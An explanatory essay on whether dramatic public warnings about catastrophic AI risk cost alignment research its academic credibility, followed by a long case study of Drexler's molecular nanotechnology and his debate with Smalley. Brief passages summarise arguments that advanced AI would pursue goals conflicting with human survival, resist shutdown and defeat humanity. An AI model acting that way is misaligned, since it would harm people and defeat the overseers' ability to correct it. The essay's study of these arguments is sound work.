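# How popular framings of catastrophic AI risk affect its credibility with academics

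## The claim that dramatic warnings cost alignment its academic standing

Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes other work on preventing harm from AI systems, such as hardening them against attack. Many people entered AI safety because they worried about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The gravest catastrophic risks are called existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

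People worried about catastrophic AI risk have been warning the general public about it for about twenty-five years. Some of them suspect that popular accounts of AI catastrophe bring recruits into alignment research but also make computer scientists take alignment less seriously. Either effect could exist without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with drawing them in. Those writings include essays on self-improving machines and a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard,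 compared the feeling to the suspicion people have of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. These accounts are decent evidence that academics looked down on alignment, but weaker evidence of why. Krueger has traced some of the disdain to overconfident claims on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, but forum posts differ from popular warnings such as bestsellers and open letters.

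Some academics have made a similar argument themselves. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed safety research, lists three possible harms of tying AI safety to existential risk. The link may exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who reject the forecasts. The review found a great deal of safety work unrelated to extinction, but a literature review cannot measure these three harms.

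A popular framing is an account of AI risk that is written for the general public rather than researchers and leads with a vivid catastrophe. Credibility is how far academics regard a claim, a person or a field as worth engaging with. It shows in what they believe and in whom they cite, publish, hire and fund. Their beliefs and actions can differ, since a professor may think the risk is real and still advise a student against writing a thesis on it. A warning's vividness doesn't determine whether it is true, and readers may also trust or distrust a warning because of who signed it.

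### Three warnings and a technical counterpart

The mildest of three well-known examples is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. They asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Much of the rest is a sober discussion of audits, liability and public money for safety research.

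The first 1,100 or so signatories included both technology executives and academics. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* adds Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*. The Quebec AI institute Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that its founder, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, had also signed. The number of signatories later reached 31,810.

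Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the number of worried experts common knowledge. So the statement was in part an attempt to make the worry more credible, and the signatories were chosen with that in mind. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Martin Hellman), Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The release's headline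 went further than the statement by putting the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had endorsed a ranking of priorities.

The third and least ambiguous example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which argues that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares is MIRI's president. In outline, they argue that developers train billions of numerical parameters whose workings they cannot read, rather than writing a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Training rewards competence, and systems that pursue goals are more competent, so training produces systems with goals, but nobody knows how to choose those goals. On their account, a system far more capable than people would therefore want things that conflict with human survival,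 and it would win the conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are not exaggerating for effect, and that they hope to rally decision-makers and ordinary people to prevent such a machine from being built.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger express the same worry in technical terms in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They also write explicitly about human extinction, but they state that the AI systems of their day posed no existential risk and that showing catastrophe to be likely is not their primary goal. They define "prepotent" AI as technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. They then sort the ways somebody might deploy such a system: developers might fail to coordinate, fail to recognise its power, fail to recognise that its aims are wrong, or release it by accident or on purpose.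 Most of the text covers twenty-nine research directions, including explaining a model's decisions, learning people's preferences and handing control back to humans at shutdown, each with a note on how the research could do harm.

These texts differ in wording, content and messenger, so we can't tell from an academic's dislike of one what they object to. This is hardest with the book, because its most dramatic sentence is also its thesis, and toning it down would change the claim. A writer can state the worry that Critch and Krueger describe more or less dramatically without changing its content.

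### How a warning might cost standing

One proposed explanation is that academics resent a field that gets public attention before it has technical results. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examines this pattern in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, and in molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds much work on AI risk. Advocates of both ideas sought and won public attention before they had done much technical work. Cryobiologists and chemists resented this, partly because ideas without compelling scientific backing were getting more attention than their own research, and partly because some of them wrongly suspected that the attention had brought funding. If alignment has met hostility for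 the same reason, that hostility should ease as the field produces more technical results.

Muehlhauser found that advocates in the same two fields also irritated scientists by disparaging established science. They spoke dismissively of cryobiology and chemistry, the disciplines from which they could most naturally have drawn talent and funds. On this account, the insults did the damage, so advocates could issue lurid warnings without losing much academic standing, provided they treated scientists in neighbouring fields with respect.

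In Muehlhauser's account, both irritants led established scientists to shut the newcomers out, which is an example of what sociologists call boundary work. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) for the way scientists attribute selected qualities to science to mark some other activity as outside it. He argued that scientists use it to gain authority and career opportunities, deny these to people they label pseudoscientists, and protect research from political interference. His first example is John Tyndall, a physicist and public lecturer in Victorian London, who described science differently depending on his rival. He presented science as empirical when arguing against the clergy, who claimed that national days of prayer cured epidemics, and he encouraged a test that would compare death rates in a hospital before and after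 the nation prayed for it. When arguing against engineers, who had built the steam engine without much help from professors, he presented science as theoretical.

Boundary work can go further than lecturing. By one cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser flags as possibly biased, cryobiologists changed society bylaws to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Chemists and officials likewise sidelined Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology. These cases don't show whether the excluded people were right. Scientists exclude both sound and unsound ideas, and they might exclude alignment whether or not a bestseller had put them off.

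Dramatic warnings also resemble science fiction. Critch and Krueger note that existential risk from AI first became popular as a fictional trope, that media reports have relied heavily on the fiction, and that this deters some academics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses the term "Terminator-aversion", after the film about murderous robots, for researchers' reflex of equating any mention of AI risk with Hollywood pseudoscience. Both accounts are conjectures by people who take the risk seriously, and neither offers data on how many researchers react this way. A film-like scenario should trigger the reflex more strongly than a description of a concrete engineering failure.

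Failed forecasts may also have cost alignment some of its standing. Hype means claims about a technology, hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence, and hype backlash is the loss of trust, funding or interest that follows when those claims disappoint people or breed resentment. AI has a long record of hype backlash, including "AI winters" in which funding dried up. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), the doctoral student Marius Hobbhahn reported that postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, and thought one reason might be their long experience of AI turning out worse than promised. Those promises were mostly hopeful, though, and the link to failed predictions of disaster is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date in their thesis, claiming only what will happen if somebody builds superintelligent AI. Forecasts can also turn out to be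 right, and Hobbhahn found the conversations easier as AI systems improved and people could picture the danger.

The last mechanism is association with a movement or a company. Donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, fund much of the AI safety work outside companies. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $205 million since January 2024, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a danger that everyone comes to think alike. Outsiders may see a warning from such a group as recruitment, and one signed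 by company executives as marketing. After the 2023 extinction statement, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The statement was short and sober, so Baker's complaint was hardly about style. If association is the problem, the same text should be more credible with different signatories.

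### Other reasons an academic might be sceptical

All five mechanisms assume that the scepticism has something to do with publicity. It may not.

The arguments for catastrophic AI risk may themselves be weak. A reviewer for the legal and security site Lawfare judged the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A change of tone would not answer these questions. Muehlhauser similarly writes that the slow growth of cryonics and nanotechnology may be entirely due to the doubtful feasibility of their founding claims.

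Alternatively, academics may not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. It also found that 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, research on supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Familiarity was associated with greater concern. The paper's explanation is that scepticism may come more from ignorance of the literature than from disagreement with it, but the same correlation would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read the literature.

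A third possibility is that researchers have an interest in rejecting the conclusion. *AI Risk Skepticism* reports fears that talk of danger will cost AI its funding and bring in regulation, and that safety work will slow projects down relative to those of less careful rivals. Hobbhahn also saw that even academics who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed their research, because they needed publications and knew that other academics might not take work on AI safety seriously. The effect of seniority is also consistent with this explanation, since a professor's status depends on the existing research programme.

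These explanations lead to different expectations about who is sceptical and what would change their minds.

| Main source of the scepticism | Effect of a sober, technical version of the argument | Where scepticism should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Popular framing | Wins more engagement than a dramatic version with the same content | Among academics who met the worry through popular accounts |
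| Weak arguments | Changes few minds, and so does any other version | No weaker among people who know the arguments well |
| Unfamiliarity | Raises concern, as would a dramatic version that explained the argument equally well | Among those who have read least |
| Professional interest | Changes little while agreement is costly | Among those with most to lose, easing when safety work brings grants and publications |

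The explanations can also reinforce one another. The survey's author suggests that cartoonish public versions of the worry are better known, even among experts, than the technical literature. If so, the popular framing would be partly responsible for the unfamiliarity, and a professor who had "never read the arguments" might have avoided them because of the films. The explanations based on weak arguments and professional interest predict much the same response to a change of wording, and only the last column distinguishes them.

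### The missing comparison

Nobody has observed an alignment field that grew without popular warnings. Yudkowsky founded MIRI some fifteen years before Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, so the same history produced both the field's recruits and its detractors. Without the warnings, alignment might have been a smaller and better respected specialism, or nobody might have started it, or computer scientists might have ignored it just the same. Critch and Krueger offered four reasons why so little technical writing on existential risk existed by 2020, and only one, the topic's association with science fiction, concerns publicity. The others are that the problem involves too many parties for a single researcher, that computer science had no habit of writing about the harms of its inventions, and that authors preferred to justify relevant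 work by its near-term uses.

A trend proves little for the same reason. Hobbhahn's conversations grew easier over about three years in which the warnings continued, but this is weak evidence against the claim because alignment's standing could have risen faster with fewer warnings. Causes are also hard to separate when events happen close together. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out eight days apart, so either could have caused any change in professors' views that spring. Muehlhauser looked back on decades of two other fields and still could not tell whether the early publicity had made much difference to their growth.

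Researchers can attempt the missing comparison in two ways. They can study other sciences where the warnings came from different people or had a different tone, though those sciences also differed in many other ways. Or they can randomly assign similar academics to read different texts. This isolates the effect of the wording, but it measures only how one reading affects one person, while a field's reputation forms over decades.

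## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2005: why scientists rejected the field's first populariser

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought the word to the public in a 1986 book, in which he promised that nanotechnology's machines would create enormous wealth and warned that they could also destroy life on Earth. By 2003 the US government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, none of it on Drexler's organisation, and a Nobel laureate in chemistry was telling him in print that he lived in a "pretend world". Muehlhauser chose his case studies largely for their resemblance to the young field of research on AI risk. Drexler's lurid warning may have damaged his standing, but the order of events makes this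 less clear than it first appears.

### Assemblers and grey goo

Drexler had the idea in 1977, while reading about molecular biology. Living cells are full of molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by linking small molecules in the order that a genetic message specifies. Drexler reasoned that if engineers learned to design machines like these, they could use them to build others that no cell has ever made. Two years later he came across a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined people arranging atoms however they liked. Drexler set out his own proposal in a scholarly article in 1981, presenting Feynman as a forerunner, and described it for the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

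The central device in the book is the assembler, a molecular machine that holds reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where its designer wants. By repeating this step, it could build almost anything that physical law permits, including another assembler. Copying makes the scheme practical, because a single assembler would take far too long to build anything large enough to see, but a population that keeps doubling soon becomes very large. Drexler predicted clean manufacturing, lives of almost unlimited length and the settlement of the solar system.

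In the grey goo scenario, assemblers that can feed on natural materials escape and keep copying themselves, and might consume the living world. Drexler discussed such dangers in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". He thought the technology was inevitable and the danger manageable, so he urged people to prepare. The year the book came out, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, to inform the public about the technology's benefits and dangers.

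Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the next two decades. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists in 2006, and analysed 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 news and opinion items from *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 press articles. They divide the history into three phases: a futurist phase up to the early 1990s, a second in which scientists took over the word "nanotechnology", and a third, from 2000, in which scientists pushed the futurists out.

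In the first phase, most scientists paid no attention to Drexler's nanotechnology and did not bother to refute it. The few who had heard of it thought it was science fiction, and much of the press coverage did consist of reviews of science fiction novels. This part of the history is the least well documented, because the items from *Science* begin only in 1991 and the interviewees were looking back some twenty years. However, a magazine from the time supports this account. The *Whole Earth Review* introduced a technical critique by the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) by remarking that nobody in the public debate had yet challenged whether the science could work.

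### Scientists adopt the word

Some researchers used the term without adopting the idea of assemblers. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered grants for nanotechnology and defined it by size alone, as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres across. This definition covered much existing physics and chemistry. Physicists could also work at this scale with the scanning tunnelling microscope, invented in 1981, which let them see single atoms. By 1990 researchers at IBM had used one to spell out their company's name in 35 atoms. Academics founded the first journal called *Nanotechnology* that year.

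Drexler's work was meanwhile becoming more technical. He received a doctorate from MIT in 1991 and published *Nanosystems*, a book of engineering calculations, in 1992. The Foresight Institute's conferences began to attract eminent speakers. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, gave keynote addresses in 1995 and 1997. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for helping to discover fullerenes, which are hollow molecules of carbon. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, spoke in 1998. A decade after Drexler had described the death of the biosphere in a popular book, leading scientists were still willing to speak at his followers' conferences.

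Scientists also had a practical reason to want a word that excited people. Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a national nanotechnology programme was one way to interest elected officials in the physical sciences. Smalley told a congressional hearing in June 1999 that nanotechnology would revolutionise industry and daily life. A pioneering physicist recalled in an interview that researchers who wanted the programme had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler". Yet Granqvist and Laurila describe Smalley's written testimony to the same hearing as an early example of scientists dismissing Drexler's vision as a dream without any scientific foundation.

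In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal spending on nanotechnology research. In the speech he invoked Feynman and the idea of arranging atoms one by one. Congress gave the existing programme a basis in law in 2003, under President George W. Bush, and Muehlhauser mistakenly gives that year as the date of its creation. The earlier date matters for any argument about cause, because mainstream scientists had secured their money before the loudest public alarm about nanotechnology began, and so had funding to lose.

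### Joy's essay and the growth of the field

Three months later, in April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products, unlike a bomb, could copy themselves. Drexler had thought people could manage runaway copying, but Joy thought nobody could control it and called for "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge.

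Bennett and Sarewitz, who study science policy, point out in *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005) that Joy was hard to dismiss as a crank or an enemy of technology, since he had helped design computing systems in common use. The major newspapers covered Joy's essay widely. Bennett and Sarewitz also counted money, papers and press mentions.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US federal funding | About $6 million (first dedicated National Science Foundation programme, 1991) | $270 million (National Nanotechnology Initiative at its start), $961 million (2004) |
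| Scientific papers with "nano" in the title | 378 (1990), 1,677 (1991) | 23,015 (2003) |
| National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title | Low tens a year (late 1980s and early 1990s) | Almost 600 (2003) |
| Mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press | 183 (1999) | 423 (2000), more than 1,750 (2003) |

Some of the growth in papers and grants is relabelling, since scientists had good reason to add a fashionable prefix to work they were already doing. Joy's essay and the Initiative appeared within months of each other, and both are plausible causes of the press figures. Bennett and Sarewitz also suspect that universities competing for the new money promoted their research harder. The funding figures are easier to interpret. Federal spending more than tripled in the four years after Joy, a prominent technologist, told the public that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity.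 Whatever its effect on Drexler, the scare did not produce a hype backlash against the field as a whole, at least in its budget.

Scientists had recently seen public hostility to genetically modified food stop its development in much of Europe, and they feared the same would happen to nanotechnology. At first they dismissed Joy's warnings, but by November 2000 they were arguing back at meetings, and the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". The alarm then grew. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, published a report that drew on the futurists' fears, and Prince Charles was among those who expressed concern. Scientists tried to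 direct attention to more ordinary risks, such as the toxicity of very small particles.

The public worry had some effect on policy. Bennett and Sarewitz see the passages on ethical and social research in the 2003 nanotechnology law as a response to the debate that started around the time of Joy's essay. But in its first four years the Initiative spent only about $10 million on research into social implications, less than 0.4% of its total spending.

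### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley became the best-known scientific opponent of assemblers with an article in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He gave two reasons why they could not work. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. Smalley argued that to steer a chemical reaction, a machine has to control all the atoms around the reaction site as well as the one it is adding. It therefore needs many manipulators, which are also made of atoms and cannot all fit into a space about a nanometre across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. Atoms tend to bond to whatever touches them, so a manipulator may be unable to release an atom in the right place.

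Drexler replied with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published on 1 December 2003 as the first of four letters. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler's first letter accused Smalley of attacking a proposal that nobody had made. Drexler's assemblers would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot. They would not pick up single atoms, so they would not need the fingers that Smalley had proved impossible. Drexler wrote that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without such fingers, so the objection could not be decisive.

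Smalley began his answer by apologising for any offence and called *Engines of Creation*, which he had read in 1991, "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". He then argued that moving molecules would take even more fingers than moving atoms, because a reactive molecule contains several atoms that all need controlling during the reaction. He accepted that something like an enzyme would work instead, but enzymes need water and so cannot make anything that is chemically unstable in it. Biology has never made steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. Smalley concluded that an assembler would either work in water and build little more than living things can, or work without water and require a kind of chemistry that has eluded chemists for centuries.

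In his second letter Drexler rejected both options. He was proposing a factory rather than an artificial organism. It would have computers, conveyors and positioning devices, but no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming machines. In ordinary chemistry molecules drift about in a liquid until they collide, whereas in the factory a machine would bring them together in a chosen orientation, many times a second, and keep them away from anything else they might react with. The atoms within each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. If a combination gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose something else to build. Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the calculations and called for an independent scientific review.

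Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but seldom the one you want. As molecules react, all the nearby atoms shift at once, and the desired product forms only if they move along a particular path. A robot arm that can move in only a few directions cannot guide them along it. That takes a larger structure that surrounds the molecules and guides them into place, which would be very like an enzyme and so would again require water. Smalley conceded that mechanical positioning might work for some reactions, but thought there would be very few.

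Drexler and Smalley had a real scientific disagreement, mainly about how many useful reactions a machine can control reliably by position alone. Their letters could not settle it because Drexler had calculations but no experiments, while Smalley drew on a chemist's experience of how reactions go wrong and did not examine the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Smalley also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that none existed.

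Smalley then changed the subject to a talk he had recently given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had written essays on nanotechnology beforehand. He had read the thirty best essays. Nearly half of those thirty children thought self-replicating robots were possible, and most of that group were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in reassuring them. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society that sympathised with Drexler, commented in 2004 that the two men had talked past each other and that Smalley had abandoned scientific argument for an emotional appeal. That is a little unfair, since the appeal came after two letters about chemistry, but the appeal does show that Smalley objected to the fear as well as to the claim that such robots were possible.

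Smalley also worried about funding. Baum reports that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. Drexler's first letter quotes Smalley urging people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from the subject, and insisting that the Initiative should go ahead. The Foresight Institute attributed Smalley's 2001 article to fear that Joy's essay would endanger government funding. The Institute was a party to the quarrel, but its explanation agrees with what Smalley said.

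### A study that disappeared from the bill

Drexler's supporters nearly got their independent review. At a House Science Committee hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology in April 2003, one witness suggested a study of what the technology could achieve. In May the committee sent the House a bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, that would have commissioned one from the National Academy of Sciences. The reviewers were to identify the main technical barriers to molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for building with assemblers, and seek a consensus on whether it was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might arrive and recommend a research agenda. A second study would have considered safety rules for self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments.

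The House and Senate agreed to change the wording. President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 3 December, two days after the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared. In the current U.S. Code, the study is to determine the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", and the safety study is instead about "responsible development". In self-assembly, some molecules form an orderly structure without anyone placing them, as water molecules do when they freeze. Manufacturers already relied on it, so The New Atlantis complained that the change had made the study useless.

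The change came from a trade association, the NanoBusiness Alliance. Nathan Tinker, an Alliance executive, said in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004) that its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the section on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines was troublesome. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies likely to have a market within about fifteen years. Tinker also doubted that anyone would learn much from a feasibility study that might cost $5 million, since it could only collect what Drexler and his colleagues had already written. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, was blunter. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic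 sci-fi notions".

The people known to have lobbied for the change represented companies, so the change is weak evidence that scientists had rejected Drexler. Modzelewski's remark is the only evidence here of what scientists wanted, and he was not a neutral witness. Some politicians were more excited by Drexler's vision than by anything the companies sold. During the House debate, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas looked forward to an "age of self-replication". The New Atlantis argued that lawmakers had voted billions of dollars for the future Drexler described but were getting stain-resistant trousers.

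### Explanations for the hostility

Muehlhauser blames the rejection on early publicity and disparagement of established scientists, but the evidence is not equally strong for both. Drexler's first technical article came out five years before his popular book, and *Nanosystems* had been available for eight years when scientists turned openly hostile. So it isn't quite right that the popular campaign came before the technical work, though it did come before any experiments, which may be what chemists cared about. Early press attention was also modest. Bennett and Sarewitz found fewer than 200 mentions of nanotechnology a year in the 1990s and thought most of them concerned laboratory advances. But Granqvist and Laurila, who sampled major American newspapers and business publications, found that Drexler's ideas and the fiction based on them dominated coverage for most of the decade. If they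 are right, chemists who followed the news had some reason to be irritated, though there was little coverage of the field.

Disparagement is easier to document. In 1998 Peterson told readers of the Foresight newsletter that "wannabes looking for funding" had taken over the word nanotechnology, and that the Institute would have to keep inventing new terms for its own goals. Chemists who had adopted the word would have disliked this. But both sides already had grounds for complaint by then, so the insults may have resulted from the quarrel as much as they caused it.

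Muehlhauser's second case is cryonics, a field whose companies have frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s. According to the same cryonicist's history that describes the threatened boycott, established cryobiologists also passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion within their professional societies, and urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics companies and shut them down. This looks like harsher treatment than Drexler received, even though cryonicists offered hope and never warned of a catastrophe. If scientists rejected both for the same reason, it must be something the two cases share, such as publicity, rudeness or doubtful science, and not a frightening message.

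Muehlhauser is very unsure how much either irritant mattered, and his choice of cases does little to settle the question. He looked for shared faults in two fields that had grown slowly, but he would also need to look for them in fields that grew quickly to know whether they mattered. His own review includes a possible example in neoliberalism, the free-market movement around the economist Friedrich Hayek. A condensed version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* reached a mass readership through *Reader's Digest* in 1945, two years before Hayek founded the society that developed the movement's ideas, and the movement flourished. The comparison is loose, because neoliberalism had wealthy backers, as Muehlhauser emphasises, and its ideas did not need laboratory testing.

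Bennett and Sarewitz think that technical objections alone cannot explain how energetically scientists attacked Drexler and Joy. If uncontrollable self-replicating machines are possible, there is a strong case for giving up some lines of research. Bennett and Sarewitz argue that most scientists find this unthinkable and so had to conclude that the machines were impossible. On this view, scientists would also have rejected a calmer version of Joy's warning, because it would have had the same implications for their work.

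The explanation fits the timing well, as the attacks intensified after Joy proposed relinquishment. But Bennett and Sarewitz present it as speculation, and it has two weaknesses. First, scientists could oppose relinquishment without denying the science. By Bennett and Sarewitz's own account, some of Joy's critics accepted that the machines might be possible but argued that nobody could stop the research. Drexler had always maintained that the dangers made it more urgent for the United States and its allies to do the research, so scientists could also have accepted his assemblers and argued for more funding. Second, Smalley was already dismissing Drexler's vision in 1999, before Joy's essay.

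Granqvist and Laurila trace the trouble to the scientists' own success in borrowing from the futurists. Drexler and the novelists had made the public and the government receptive to nanotechnology, and scientists used that excitement to win funding. But they could not control what the word meant to everyone else. To a layperson, a chemist who promised a revolution and talked about self-replicating molecules sounded much like Drexler. When Drexler's machines began to frighten people, scientists had to do conspicuous boundary work to show that their research was different. Those who had benefited most from the association had the most to gain by renouncing it, and Smalley fits that description closely.

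This account is the best documented, and it explains why cooperation turned into hostility. Its claim that the futurists first opened the way for the field is harder to judge. Smalley's testimony about his own career and the language of Clinton's speech both support it. But the new microscopes, the British grants defined by size and the tighter physics budgets would all have existed without Drexler, and a study of one country's history cannot show whether they would have been enough to establish the field without him.

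The trade press may have made the two sides look further apart than they were. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, examined how the Drexler–Smalley exchange came about and what *Chemical & Engineering News* and similar publications contributed to it. They call such outlets "para-scientific", meaning close to scientific journals but also written for investors, officials and other audiences. They argue that journalists and editors recruited the two men into a contest, turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed positions. The magazine's introduction did frame the question as whether assemblers were physically possible, a yes-or-no question that left no place for a chemist who thought some assembler-like devices might work for some purposes in fifty years.

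### What Drexler would have changed

Six months after the exchange, Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the dangers. He regretted the name "grey goo", and wrote that fewer people would have heard of the scenario if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had started earlier to describe a desktop factory with a fan and rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer, so that people would not have pictured swarms of bugs.

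The first regret is strictly about framing, because a duller name would have left the claim unchanged. The second is partly about content, because a desktop factory that does not copy itself is a different machine from a free-roaming assembler and poses much less danger of an accident. Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had just published an article arguing that nobody would have a reason to build anything like a runaway replicator, since factories would be simpler and more efficient. By then Drexler was more worried about deliberate uses of the technology, especially in war. So he was in part correcting an earlier technical picture, which better public relations in 1986 could not have done.

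The Foresight Institute did tone down its message. In January 2004 Peterson announced a shift towards the beneficial uses of molecular manufacturing, and in October 2005 the Institute relaunched itself with more attention to near-term applications. Granqvist and Laurila's study ends there, so they cannot say whether the new tone won back any scientists. Even with later data, this would be a weak test of whether milder framing restores credibility, because a change of tone was unlikely to undo a reputation formed over twenty years.

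### Whether the chemistry was doubtful

Scientists may simply have rejected assemblers because they had good reason to think that assemblers would not work. The best evidence is the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the review that Congress commissioned instead of the one Drexler's supporters had wanted. *A Matter of Size* quickly answered Congress's question about self-assembly, since manufacturers were already using it for materials and simple devices. The committee then also considered the broader question of whether people could build complex systems with molecular precision.

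Its members found the idea hard to evaluate because many of the key steps had not been demonstrated experimentally. Drexler relied on accepted science, they wrote, but described devices that no one could yet build, and calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. They concluded that the systems' speed, error rates, efficiency and range of reactions "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They placed the work outside the mainstream of science and engineering, and compared it with studies of space elevators and with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, which turned out to be right.

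A few experiments gave Drexler's ideas some support. Physicists had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and an Australian team had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee thought these slow, delicate procedures were very far from a molecular factory. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theoretical models. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* treated this as encouragement.

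The committee's verdict supports neither Drexler nor Smalley. Drexler was more confident than the evidence allowed, and so was Smalley when he called assemblers impossible. The committee also stated, without citing a survey, that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could eventually do. If so, the typical expert held a position that was missing from the magazine debate, as one would expect from Kaplan and Radin's analysis.

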